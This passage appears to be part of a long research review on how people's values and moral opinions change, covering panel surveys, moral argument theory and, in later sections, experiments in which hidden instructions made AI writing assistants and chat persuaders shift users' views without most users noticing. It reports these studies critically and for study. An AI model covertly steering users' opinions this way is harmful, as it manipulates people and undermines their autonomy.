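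For each person, they subtracted the earlier score for each value from the later one. They then used a statistical method that places values close together if they tend to change in the same direction and far apart if they tend to change in opposite directions. In each of the four studies, the values formed a circle much like Schwartz's, with two departures from the expected order. In three of the studies, universalism and benevolence were swapped.

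Some of this opposition comes from how the scores are calculated. Three of the studies used ipsatised scores, which must add up to zero for each person, so one value can rise only if others fall. If ten values changed independently and with equal variance before this adjustment, the adjustment alone would produce a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, between the changes in any two of them. Because this effect is the same for every pair, it can't explain why changes in power correlate more negatively with changes in universalism than with changes in achievement. Bardi and colleagues make essentially this point.

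The pattern is a weak guide to how one person will change, though. The circle's two dimensions accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in how values changed. Smallenbroek and colleagues also cite European research in which the values of more than 30% of people did not fit Schwartz's structure. Among the young Dutch adults, the opposed values of security and self-direction both rose, while stimulation and power fell. So Ruth could come to care more about safety without caring less about her independence, if she cares less about excitement or status instead.

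### Parenthood, migration and work

The events that come with age, such as marriage, children, jobs and illness, may change values more than age itself does. The Australian adults in the study by Bardi and colleagues reported which of 33 events had happened to them in the two years between surveys. Each event had a score for how disruptive it was, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher total scores had changed more overall (a correlation of 0.25), while older people had changed less (−0.15). Together, events and age explained about 8% of the variation in how much people changed. Tradition was the only value whose amount of change was clearly related to events, though some people seem to have become more traditional and others less.

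Studies of particular events are more informative about the direction in which values change. Bardi and Goodwin review research by Kohn and Schooler, who found that employees in jobs requiring independent decisions had become more self-directed ten years later. In two other studies, business students came to value self-enhancement more and concern for others less during their course.

The evidence on parenthood is less direct. In one British experiment, students who imagined having a child gave more weight to self-transcendence, but the effect was brief and they had no new child to look after. Another study found that men's and women's values differed more after they became parents. Smallenbroek and Stanciu note that young Dutch adults became more concerned with others at the age when people there usually start families, but did not test whether the parents among them had changed more than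 the rest.

Bardi and Goodwin cite a finding that young immigrants adopted the values of their new country more readily than older ones. The language of a questionnaire can exaggerate such changes. Chinese participants fluent in English who answered in English gave more weight to individualistic values than others who answered in Chinese. A migrant who answers a survey in one language before moving and in another afterwards might therefore appear to have changed more than she has.

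People also choose many of these events, so their values may have led to the event rather than resulted from it. *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) uses three studies that followed people over time to examine whether values already fit a new setting at the start or adapt to it later. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe similar research on English police trainees, who were tested before training and nine months later. It supported self-selection, in that people who already held certain values seemed more likely to develop them further. If Ruth joined the police at forty and valued security more at fifty, the job might have changed her values, or a change already under way might have led her to apply.

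### What a single question can reveal

Averages for broad values can hide opposite trends in their parts. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to individual questions as well as the broad values those questions measure. Their data came from an online *TIME* magazine quiz that told people which *Star Wars* character they most resembled. The 80,814 participants, aged 18 to 75, rated how well twenty short descriptions of a person fitted them. Their average age was only 27.5. Each took part once, so the results can't separate the effects of age from those of generation.

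Two questions measured conformity. After the researchers adjusted for the other answers, older people scored higher on the question about respect and lower on the one about behaving properly. In the measure of tradition, valuing tradition itself was linked to being older, but religion was not. Older people's lower achievement ratings came almost entirely from the question about being successful rather than the one about getting ahead.

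Gvirtz and colleagues found that the four higher-order values explained 4.4% of the variation in people's ages. The twenty separate questions explained 12.1%, so averaging them into four values lost nearly two thirds of the information about age. Even the separate questions predicted age poorly. Predictions from the higher-order values correctly identified the older of two randomly chosen people about 55% of the time, compared with 61% for the separate questions. Accuracy reached 70% only when the two people were more than twenty years apart.

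The quiz measured security with two questions, one about being organised and one about wanting a stable government. Their reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.29, which implies a correlation of about 0.17 between the two answers. Ruth's security score could therefore rise because she had become tidier. Asking her about crime and surveillance would be a better way to predict her view of street cameras than using her security score, and her conservation score would be an even worse guide.

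### From an average to Ruth

In the 2024 Dutch study, age, sex, generation, time in the panel and the state of the economy together explained between 0.4% and 5.7% of the variation in each value. The lowest figure was for self-direction, so knowing all this about Ruth would barely help predict how much she values her independence. Lasting differences between people explained far more, from 41% to 57%. Ruth's present values therefore predict her future values much better than her age does.

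Even so, people's ratings change considerably. Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.44 between ratings given twelve years apart, and only 0.34 in the youngest generation. These figures overstate how much values change, because measurement error also lowers the correlation. Even ratings given one year apart had a correlation of only 0.53. If nobody's values really changed in a year, that shortfall would be due entirely to error, and correcting for it would raise the twelve-year correlation to 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83. Some people's values probably do change within a year, in which case the corrected figure would be lower.

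The German activists are the closest match for a forecast about Ruth, since they were followed from about age 28 to 46. Their rating of conservation rose by 0.49 points on average. Smallenbroek and colleagues report that individual trends varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points per four years. Over the 18 years of the study, that comes to 0.17 × 4.5, or 0.77 points, so the average rise was 0.49 / 0.77 = 0.64 standard deviations. If the trends follow a normal curve, about 74% of the activists were moving towards conservation. The same calculation gives about 60% moving in the usual direction for self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Openness ended where it began, so the chance of correctly predicting the direction of one person's change is about even.

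The 74% applies to Ruth's underlying trend, and predictions of her actual ratings would be less accurate. The variances in the paper imply that people's ratings scattered around their own trends by about 0.8 points. A measured change includes the scatter of two ratings, so the spread of measured changes is √(0.77² + 0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.37 points. The chance that Ruth's rating rises is then about 64%, not far above the 60% in the invented example.

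Even these figures overstate how well a forecaster could have done in 1999, because they rely on an average that nobody knew until 2017. She would have had to use an average from other people and another period. If she had used the change that Smallenbroek and Stanciu report for New Zealand, she would have predicted a fall in conservation.

Knowing Ruth's first rating would help more. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between people's ratings of security twelve years apart was 0.45. If Ruth's first rating is one standard deviation below average, her expected rating twelve years later is 0.45 standard deviations below, a rise of 0.55 relative to other people, before any effect of ageing. Later ratings vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.45²), or 0.89, so the chance of a rise is about 73%. But much of that rise would be regression to the mean, so a forecaster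 could predict her rating correctly even if what she values hadn't changed.

These surveys did not ask people whether they had noticed their values changing. Bardi and Goodwin define a value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, whether or not the person is aware of it. The activists' rise in conservation averaged less than 0.03 points a year on a nine-point scale, but a small average change doesn't show that people failed to notice it, and those who changed much more than average may have been well aware of it. Researchers who already have people's earlier ratings could find out by asking them whether each value has become more or less important to them and comparing their answers with the changes in their ratings.

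## Which moral opinions gain ground, and whether individuals move

Age trends do little to predict what Ruth will come to value, but public opinion on some moral issues has moved in one direction for decades. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) notes that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later this view was so rare that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question. Supporters may have changed their minds, or they may have died and been replaced by younger people who had never held this view.

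### Arguments that persuade everyone

Moral argument theory, developed by Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and colleagues, is meant to predict which opinions will spread. It uses a distinction from moral foundations theory between "individualising" arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and "binding" arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. The theory assumes that individualising arguments persuade nearly everyone, while binding arguments persuade moral conservatives but not moral liberals. The side of an issue with better individualising arguments therefore has an "argument advantage" and should gain support, with a larger advantage producing faster gains.

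In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to show why conservatives can be expected to follow liberals. Suppose there are 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives, each group is evenly split on an issue, and everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. Half of the 1,000 liberals who are opposed hear an argument in favour, and if it persuades 10% of them, 50 switch. Half of the 1,000 liberals who are in favour hear an argument against, but that argument relies more on concerns liberals don't share, so it persuades only 5% of them, and 25 switch. Support among liberals therefore grows by 25. Both arguments persuade 10% of the conservatives who hear them, so 50 switch each way and their support doesn't change. In the next round, supporters are a slight majority of the whole population, so conservatives hear slightly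 more arguments in favour, and support among them grows by about one person. It keeps growing as long as support is higher among liberals.

Nobody is born or dies in this model, so all of the change comes from people changing their minds. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the assumption about persuasion in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues and report some support for the assumption. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had mixed results.

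### Same-sex marriage, step by step

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes how to measure an argument advantage. Participants answer a moral question with yes or no. From a list of general arguments, they tick those that justify their answer, then those they think the other side would use. If 70% tick "someone is denied his or her rights" as a reason to allow same-sex marriage and 10% tick it as a reason to forbid it, allowing it scores 0.6 on that argument. The argument advantage is the average of these scores over all the individualising arguments, and it can range from −1 to 1. The scores are about the same whether the researchers ask men or women, or supporters or opponents.

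Same-sex marriage has an advantage of 0.47, one of the highest among the 98 General Social Survey opinions the researchers listed. People mostly defend it with arguments about fairness and liberty, and oppose it with arguments about purity and authority.

To turn a score into a forecast, Strimling and colleagues use log-odds, log(*y* / (1 − *y*)), where *y* is the share of people in favour. This keeps the forecasts between 0% and 100%. At each time step, the log-odds shift by a constant amount:

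*c* = α + β × argument advantage

The researchers estimated α and β from the trends of many opinions at once. With data up to 2010, α was 0.01 and β was 0.23. Same-sex marriage has an advantage of 0.47, so its *c* is 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.47, or about 0.118. If support starts at 50%, it reaches 53% after one step and 76% after ten. If it starts at 90%, one step adds only about one percentage point. Legal marijuana, with an advantage of 0.19, would go from 50% to 63% in ten steps.

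Approval of spanking, the subject of the memory experiments, scores −0.36 and should become less common. Approval of wiretapping, the issue on the list closest to Ruth's cameras, scores −0.25, so the theory predicts that Americans will become less willing to accept surveillance. The German activists came to value conservation more as they aged, but this is compatible with the prediction, because people could become more accepting of surveillance as they age while each generation starts out less accepting than the one before.

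### How accurate the forecasts were

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues compared the theory with 44 years of GSS answers and found that it predicted the direction and speed of change well. A later analysis of 35 policies, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trend, so argument advantage accounts for about 62% of the variance in trends.

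Correlating with past trends is easier than forecasting future ones. In a 2022 paper, Strimling and colleagues tested how well the method would have predicted 63 opinions in 2018 from earlier data. They compared its predictions with those from two simple assumptions, that opinions would not change and that each past trend would continue. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

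| Data up to | No change | Past trend continues | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The method beat both alternatives over four years or more, but not by much, because extending past trends gave most of the same improvement over assuming no change. It also benefited from hindsight, since the argument scores came from surveys done years after 2010, and an opinion that has already won may seem easier to justify. The agreement between supporters and opponents makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

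The researchers therefore also published forecasts for 2020 before the GSS released that year's answers. They got the direction right for about two thirds of the opinions, or three quarters if they left out issues affected by one-off events. Both rates are better than chance, though a slow trend may be hard to distinguish from polling noise over only two years.

The theory has also predicted opinion change outside the United States. Strimling and colleagues report that earlier studies found its predictions highly accurate in the United Kingdom. Their own 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies and included a test registered in advance. Argument advantage predicted how opinion had changed worldwide, and its effect was stronger in societies that rely more on individualising arguments. The researchers pooled trends from many countries to reduce noise, so the result is weaker evidence about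 any one country.

Some issues fit the theory poorly. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling gives euthanasia as an example of an issue on which opinion changes slowly, because both sides have powerful arguments. But legal euthanasia has an advantage of 0.25 in the list of 98 scores, higher than that of legal marijuana, on which American opinion has shifted considerably. The theory also leaves out court rulings, statements by political leaders and changes in the arguments themselves.

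### Three answers from the same person

The GSS usually questions different people each time, so its trends can't show whether anyone changed their mind. But between 2006 and 2014 it also ran three panels, each of which questioned the same adults three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used them to compare two accounts of how people answer. In the "active updating" account, a person adjusts her last answer, and the adjustment lasts. In the "settled dispositions" account, her mood or the news may push an answer away from a fixed baseline, but the effect doesn't carry over to her next answer.

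The two accounts make different predictions about the third answer. If changes last, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people have a fixed baseline, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to 183 survey items:

predicted third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of that predictive power that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change.

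Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 items, about 40%. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. The question of whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion had one of the higher values, 0.62. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer to it between the first and second surveys. If they had only been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their opinion permanently.

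That figure is too low, because 129 is the expected number only if all 257 were wavering. If *x* people really changed and kept their new answer, only the other 257 − *x* would split evenly. Then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so *x* is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey use the same method to estimate that lasting change affected less than 1% of people for most items and at most 5% for any item. Those figures may also need doubling, but lasting change would still be rare over two years.

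Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with a method that uses all three answers rather than only predicting the last. They analysed each item separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them, active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. They stress that even when a person's opinion is settled, their answers can vary a lot around a fixed baseline.

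The 2020 test also cannot detect a shift that everyone shares, which matters for moral argument theory. If everyone moved half a point towards approval, their order would stay the same, and the shift would change α without raising φ. The 2021 method can detect such a shift. A model with no lasting individual change and no change in the average fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably, though only 53% well. But most opinions shift so little in four years that this is a weak test of change over forty years.

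### Where people did change

People's answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the issue's prominence when leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Opinion on marijuana also shifted, but they found only weak signs that individuals changed their minds, and conclude that the shift came mainly from one generation replacing another. The difference between the two issues fits both moral argument theory, which gives same-sex marriage the larger advantage, and the influence of political leaders equally well.

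Other exceptions were public behaviours, such as belonging to a party, attending church or going to a bar. A person who joins a church makes friends there, who give her reasons to keep going. Some questions also changed meaning though their wording stayed the same. For example, confidence in the executive branch showed the most lasting change, but only in the panel that spanned a change of president.

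Age mattered less than theories of impressionable youth suggest. Of the 108 items with some evidence of lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. In most of these, younger people changed more. For some, including whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age thirty. For eight items, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people changed more, perhaps because younger people had not yet had to think about the question.

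### How a society can change when few people do

Public opinion can shift a lot without any adult changing their mind. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 78, so that one in sixty is replaced each year. If 30% of those who die hold an opinion and 80% of those who turn 18 do, support for it rises by about 0.83 percentage points a year. That is more than eight points in a decade, and anyone who knew the opinions of the young and the old could predict it.

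Jansson and Strimling reply that opinion has moved too fast for differences between generations to explain. We can check this roughly with the forecasting results, in which the 63 opinions typically moved by 6.7 points between 2010 and 2018. Some of that is polling noise, but even if the two-year change of 2.9 points was all noise, about 6 points would remain (√(6.7² − 2.9²)). For replacement alone to produce this in the invented population, the people entering would have to differ from those leaving by 45 points. Some issues may divide the generations that sharply, but it would be surprising if most did. However, the 6.7-point figure gives extra weight to the opinions that moved most.

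Rare individual changes can make up some of the difference. If 1% of adults permanently switch to supporting a position every two years, and none stop supporting it, support rises by four points in eight years. Some people will switch the other way, so the real contribution is probably smaller. Kiley and Vaisey are right that few people change in any short period, but this doesn't mean that individual change contributes little to a long trend.

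Moral argument theory could also correctly predict which side gains support but be wrong about whose views change. If people weigh the arguments mainly while young and then keep their views, the side with the advantage would gain support with each new generation. The correlation between argument scores and trends would look much the same as if adults had changed their minds.

Longer panels are the best way to settle how much adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that short panels miss changes that follow events such as parenthood, and uses six long-running panels to test a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible. The Dutch ratings of values also suggest a mixture of stability and change. If people's ratings only fluctuated around a fixed baseline, two ratings should correlate equally well however far apart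 they were. If every change lasted, the correlation would keep falling as the gap grew. In the Dutch panel, the correlation was only somewhat lower after twelve years than after one, which suggests a mostly settled baseline that drifts slowly, though the youngest generation changed more.

Someone's answers to a survey question may vary around the same average for years without a considered opinion behind them. In the dissertation *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley uses 544 items from ten panels to examine whether people who answer this way are expressing durable opinions or putting together answers on the spot from whatever considerations they have in memory.

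If Ruth tells an assistant that she now supports the cameras after years of opposing them, these results suggest that it should not simply replace her old answer with the new one. On most issues, the average of a person's past answers predicts her next answer at least as well as her latest one does. The assistant would have more reason to expect the change to last if street cameras had become a major political issue, or if Ruth had joined a group that campaigns for them.

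If a system serves the average opinion of a whole society, its target can go out of date even if nobody has changed their mind, because people who were too young to be asked the first time now count toward the average. Asking the same people again would not reveal this change.

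## Writers whose opinions shift towards an AI assistant's

In the long-running surveys, opinions mostly changed slowly, and researchers could only guess at the causes. An AI writing assistant can shift an opinion in the few minutes it takes to write a paragraph. When its suggestions for continuing a sentence favour one side of an issue, its users tend to end up nearer that side. In these experiments, the researchers chose which side the assistant favoured and randomly assigned people to use it or not, so they know what moved people and in which direction.

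### An assistant with a view on social media

The later experiments build on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). In that study, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. When a writer paused, the assistant showed a suggested continuation in grey, letter by letter, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

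Before sending the writer's text to the model, the software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good or, for the other group, why it is bad. At first, when writers argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions tended to support that view too, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

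The assistant had a large effect on the essays. People who wrote without help argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. Those with the favourable assistant were reported to be 2.04 times more likely to argue this. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes them as twice as likely to write a paragraph that agrees with the assistant, but the figure counts sentences. It also comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably a ratio of odds. That would put their share of favourable sentences at about 44%, rather than the 57% that a ratio of probabilities would give.

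The writers' opinions shifted less than their essays did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. The essays had shifted by about 0.5, so anyone who judged the writers' opinions by their essays would have thought they had moved more than twice as far as they had. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates this kind of distortion. An assistant that profiled Ruth from letters it had helped her write could make the same mistake.

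Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had believed before taking part, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed them to it. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have started out alike on average, but their recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations. This looks like the recall bias in the spanking experiments. If 0.14 is the gap between an assisted group and the unaided one, the error in recall was about 70% of the shift in opinion, similar to the spanking experiments. If it is the gap between the two assisted groups, whose opinions were about 0.41 standard deviations apart, the error was only about a third of the difference in opinion.

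### Five more issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*.

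*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey in which the question about testing was hidden among unrelated ones.

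People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. They also moved further than those who read the list. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. These people may differ from the others because they chose not to accept any, but that probably doesn't explain their shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average.

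The second experiment is stronger because the researchers had measured people's opinions weeks before, so the first answers were unlikely to be fresh in anyone's mind. This reduces the worry about commitment. The 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, while those of the unaided writers showed no such shift.

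These results make it unlikely that the 2023 finding applies only to social media, a topic Jakesch and colleagues picked partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Many Americans do have settled views on the death penalty. But four researchers worked on both papers, so the results are not an independent replication.

In a related experiment by Lee, Liu and Bai, described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, 672 people used an AI writing assistant to evaluate job candidates. When its suggestions described a woman called Jennifer as having stereotypically male traits, participants judged her more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. Someone who sets an assistant's slant may therefore cause an unintended shift in opinion as well as the intended one.

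### What the writers were unaware of

The claim that people are unaware of these shifts is based on two questions. In 2023, people who had used the assistant said how much they agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Participants in the 2026 experiments answered questions on the same two points.

Most participants did not notice the bias. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those in the 2026 experiments called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In 2023, people who already agreed with the assistant were less likely to notice that it was one-sided (10%) than people who disagreed with it (30%). Some writers may have noticed the bias without reporting it, because the question's wording gave them no good way to say that the suggestions were reasonable but one-sided.

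Only a minority said the assistant had influenced them. In 2023, 34% of those who shared its view and about 20% of those who did not said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. In the 2026 experiments, according to Dolan, most participants completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Neither question asks whether the person's opinion has changed. A writer could realise that she opposes the death penalty more firmly than she did an hour ago and believe this is because she thought it through. She would have noticed the change but mistaken its cause. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* says that participants tended not to notice that their thinking had changed, but these questions can't show that.

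Many of those who denied any influence may also have been right. In 2023, 45% rather than 35% of writers with the favourable assistant ended up saying that social media is good. The assistant could have produced that result by changing the answers of as few as one writer in ten, and more people than that acknowledged an influence. The larger shift in 2026 is harder to explain this way. If nobody moved by more than one point on the five-point scale, an average shift of nearly half a point means that nearly half the writers moved. But if some moved by two or three points, the number could be much smaller. The second experiment recorded earlier opinions, so its data could show whether people who denied being influenced had moved as far as those who admitted it. That comparison would be much better evidence that people were unaware of being influenced than the totals for the whole group.

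### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the suggestions were biased. Neither message reduced the shift, although telling people about the bias should help if they are swayed because they don't see it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

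Press accounts differ on what the writers were warned about. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "We told people before, and after" that the AI was biased. The difference matters because a notice about mistakes gives a writer no reason to distrust a one-sided argument that contains no factual errors, such as the constitutional case against the death penalty.

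The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose the participants were divided evenly into four groups of about 274 (unaided, assisted, warned before and told after) and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. A warning that removed a third of a half-point shift could easily have gone undetected, though one that removed all of it would have shown up.

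To correct for the bias, someone who learns of it only after writing would also need to know how far her opinion has moved, and people are poor at remembering their earlier opinions. Showing them their original answer might work better, as it seemed to in the experiment on television violence. Science News reports that Naaman uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This limits how much the assistant can steer his first ideas and also leaves him a record to compare with his later views.

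### Whether people persuade themselves by writing

The researchers favour the explanation that the assistant changes what people write, and that writing changes what they think. This fits the older essay-writing experiments and the choice blindness studies. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between three of the proposed reasons why writing has this effect. Two are cognitive dissonance and self-perception, which psychologists have also used to explain misremembered attitudes. The third is biased scanning, in which writing leaves people thinking mostly of one side's arguments.

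An experiment could distinguish these explanations. If biased scanning is the cause, asking people to list arguments for the other side before the survey should remove much of the shift. That should reduce the shift less if people are easing dissonance by defending what they wrote. If they are inferring their opinion from the essay, the shift should be largest in people who had no firm opinion beforehand.

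A simpler possibility is that the suggestions contain good arguments that convince people. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the assistant affected essays from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade gradually. This is weak evidence, because the assistant supplied part of the text from the start, so we can't tell from the sentences when the writers' own opinions changed.

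The group that read a fixed list provides a better test. The same arguments had less effect as a list than as suggestions, so the information alone cannot explain the whole effect. But participants may have paid more attention to suggestions that kept appearing at the cursor, where they were looking, than to a list they could skim. The extra effect could come from reading the arguments more closely rather than from writing them down.

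People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which seems hard to explain by self-persuasion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a similar writing task while replaying the session on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The interviewees described pausing to plan a sentence and finding a suggested one already there. They stopped thinking about what they wanted to say and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort. One writer had meant to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong".

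In the logs, people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after accounting for suggested text they accepted. So a writer who never accepts a suggestion may still write an essay on the assistant's themes, and persuade herself by writing it. The logs can't fully establish that suggestions have this effect, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about it, which would produce some of the same correlation.

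The interviews also show that some writers noticed the influence, although Bhat and colleagues conclude that writers did not notice it and felt in full control because they could always delete a suggestion. Looking back, one writer said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance," and added that this was fine. Another saw early on that the suggestions were suspiciously positive. Feeling in control may explain the lack of resistance better than unawareness does, since the writers had approved each sentence and saw no reason to object to the overall result.

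### Conversations with an AI persuader

A writing assistant influences people while seeming to help them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the persuasion was open. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did not tell participants whether the partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people, relative to a chat about something non-political, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

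| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's opinions shifted. Nobody varied the number of claims alone, so length and speed may have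 effects of their own. But the result is further evidence that reading arguments shifts people's opinions a good deal, whether or not they also write any.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them can therefore still misjudge the quality of what persuaded them. However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's opinions changed, but not whether they noticed the change.

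### How long the shifts last

The writing experiments measured opinions only shortly after the essay, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. The best evidence on how long such shifts last comes from the conversation experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

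Effects on behaviour faded too. In a separate study, an AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give an extra 7 pence. The researchers could detect neither effect when they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained after several months. The writing assistant's initial effect was similar in size, at half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If it faded at the same rate, about 0.07 of a point would remain after the same period. But people may hold on to arguments they have written for longer than arguments they have read. Some fading is still likely, because the shifts in the Swedish experiments with swapped political answers, which participants also had to state or defend, shrank by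 40% to 64% within a week.

A single session is also a poor model of everyday use. If someone writes with the same assistant every day, each session might renew the shift before it fades, or she might get used to the suggestions and stop reading them. Deployed assistants' suggestions are probably less slanted than those in these experiments, so each session would shift opinions less.

### Who can predict the shift

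Whoever sets an assistant's slant can predict which way its users' opinions will shift without knowing anything about the users. Unlike forecasts about age or moral arguments, this one is made by someone who helps to cause the change. In the 2023 experiment, a couple of short hidden instructions were enough to set the direction. Users would struggle to make the same forecast, since most of them think the assistant's suggestions are balanced.

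The shift is much easier to predict for a group than for one person. With a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, a randomly chosen writer with the favourable assistant would rate social media higher than a randomly chosen unaided writer only about 56% of the time. With 500 people in each group, the assisted group's average would be higher more than 99% of the time. A shift of this size is enough to matter in a close vote. Naaman told Science News that swinging 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election.

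An assistant may also have a slant that nobody chose, because of its training data or an objective that rewards influence. Perhaps nobody would then foresee the shift in users' opinions, but developers could still find the slant by having people rate a sample of the assistant's suggestions, as the researchers did to check their instructions. This is much easier than detecting the change in each user.

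If Ruth's assistant helps her write to the town council about the cameras and then asks what she thinks of them, its suggestions will have influenced her answer. Her opinion from before she started writing would be a better guide to what she thought without its help. If she has changed her mind for good reasons, she should still hold the new opinion some weeks later, provided the assistant has not helped her write about cameras in the meantime.

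## Repeated moral judgments: changed values or noise

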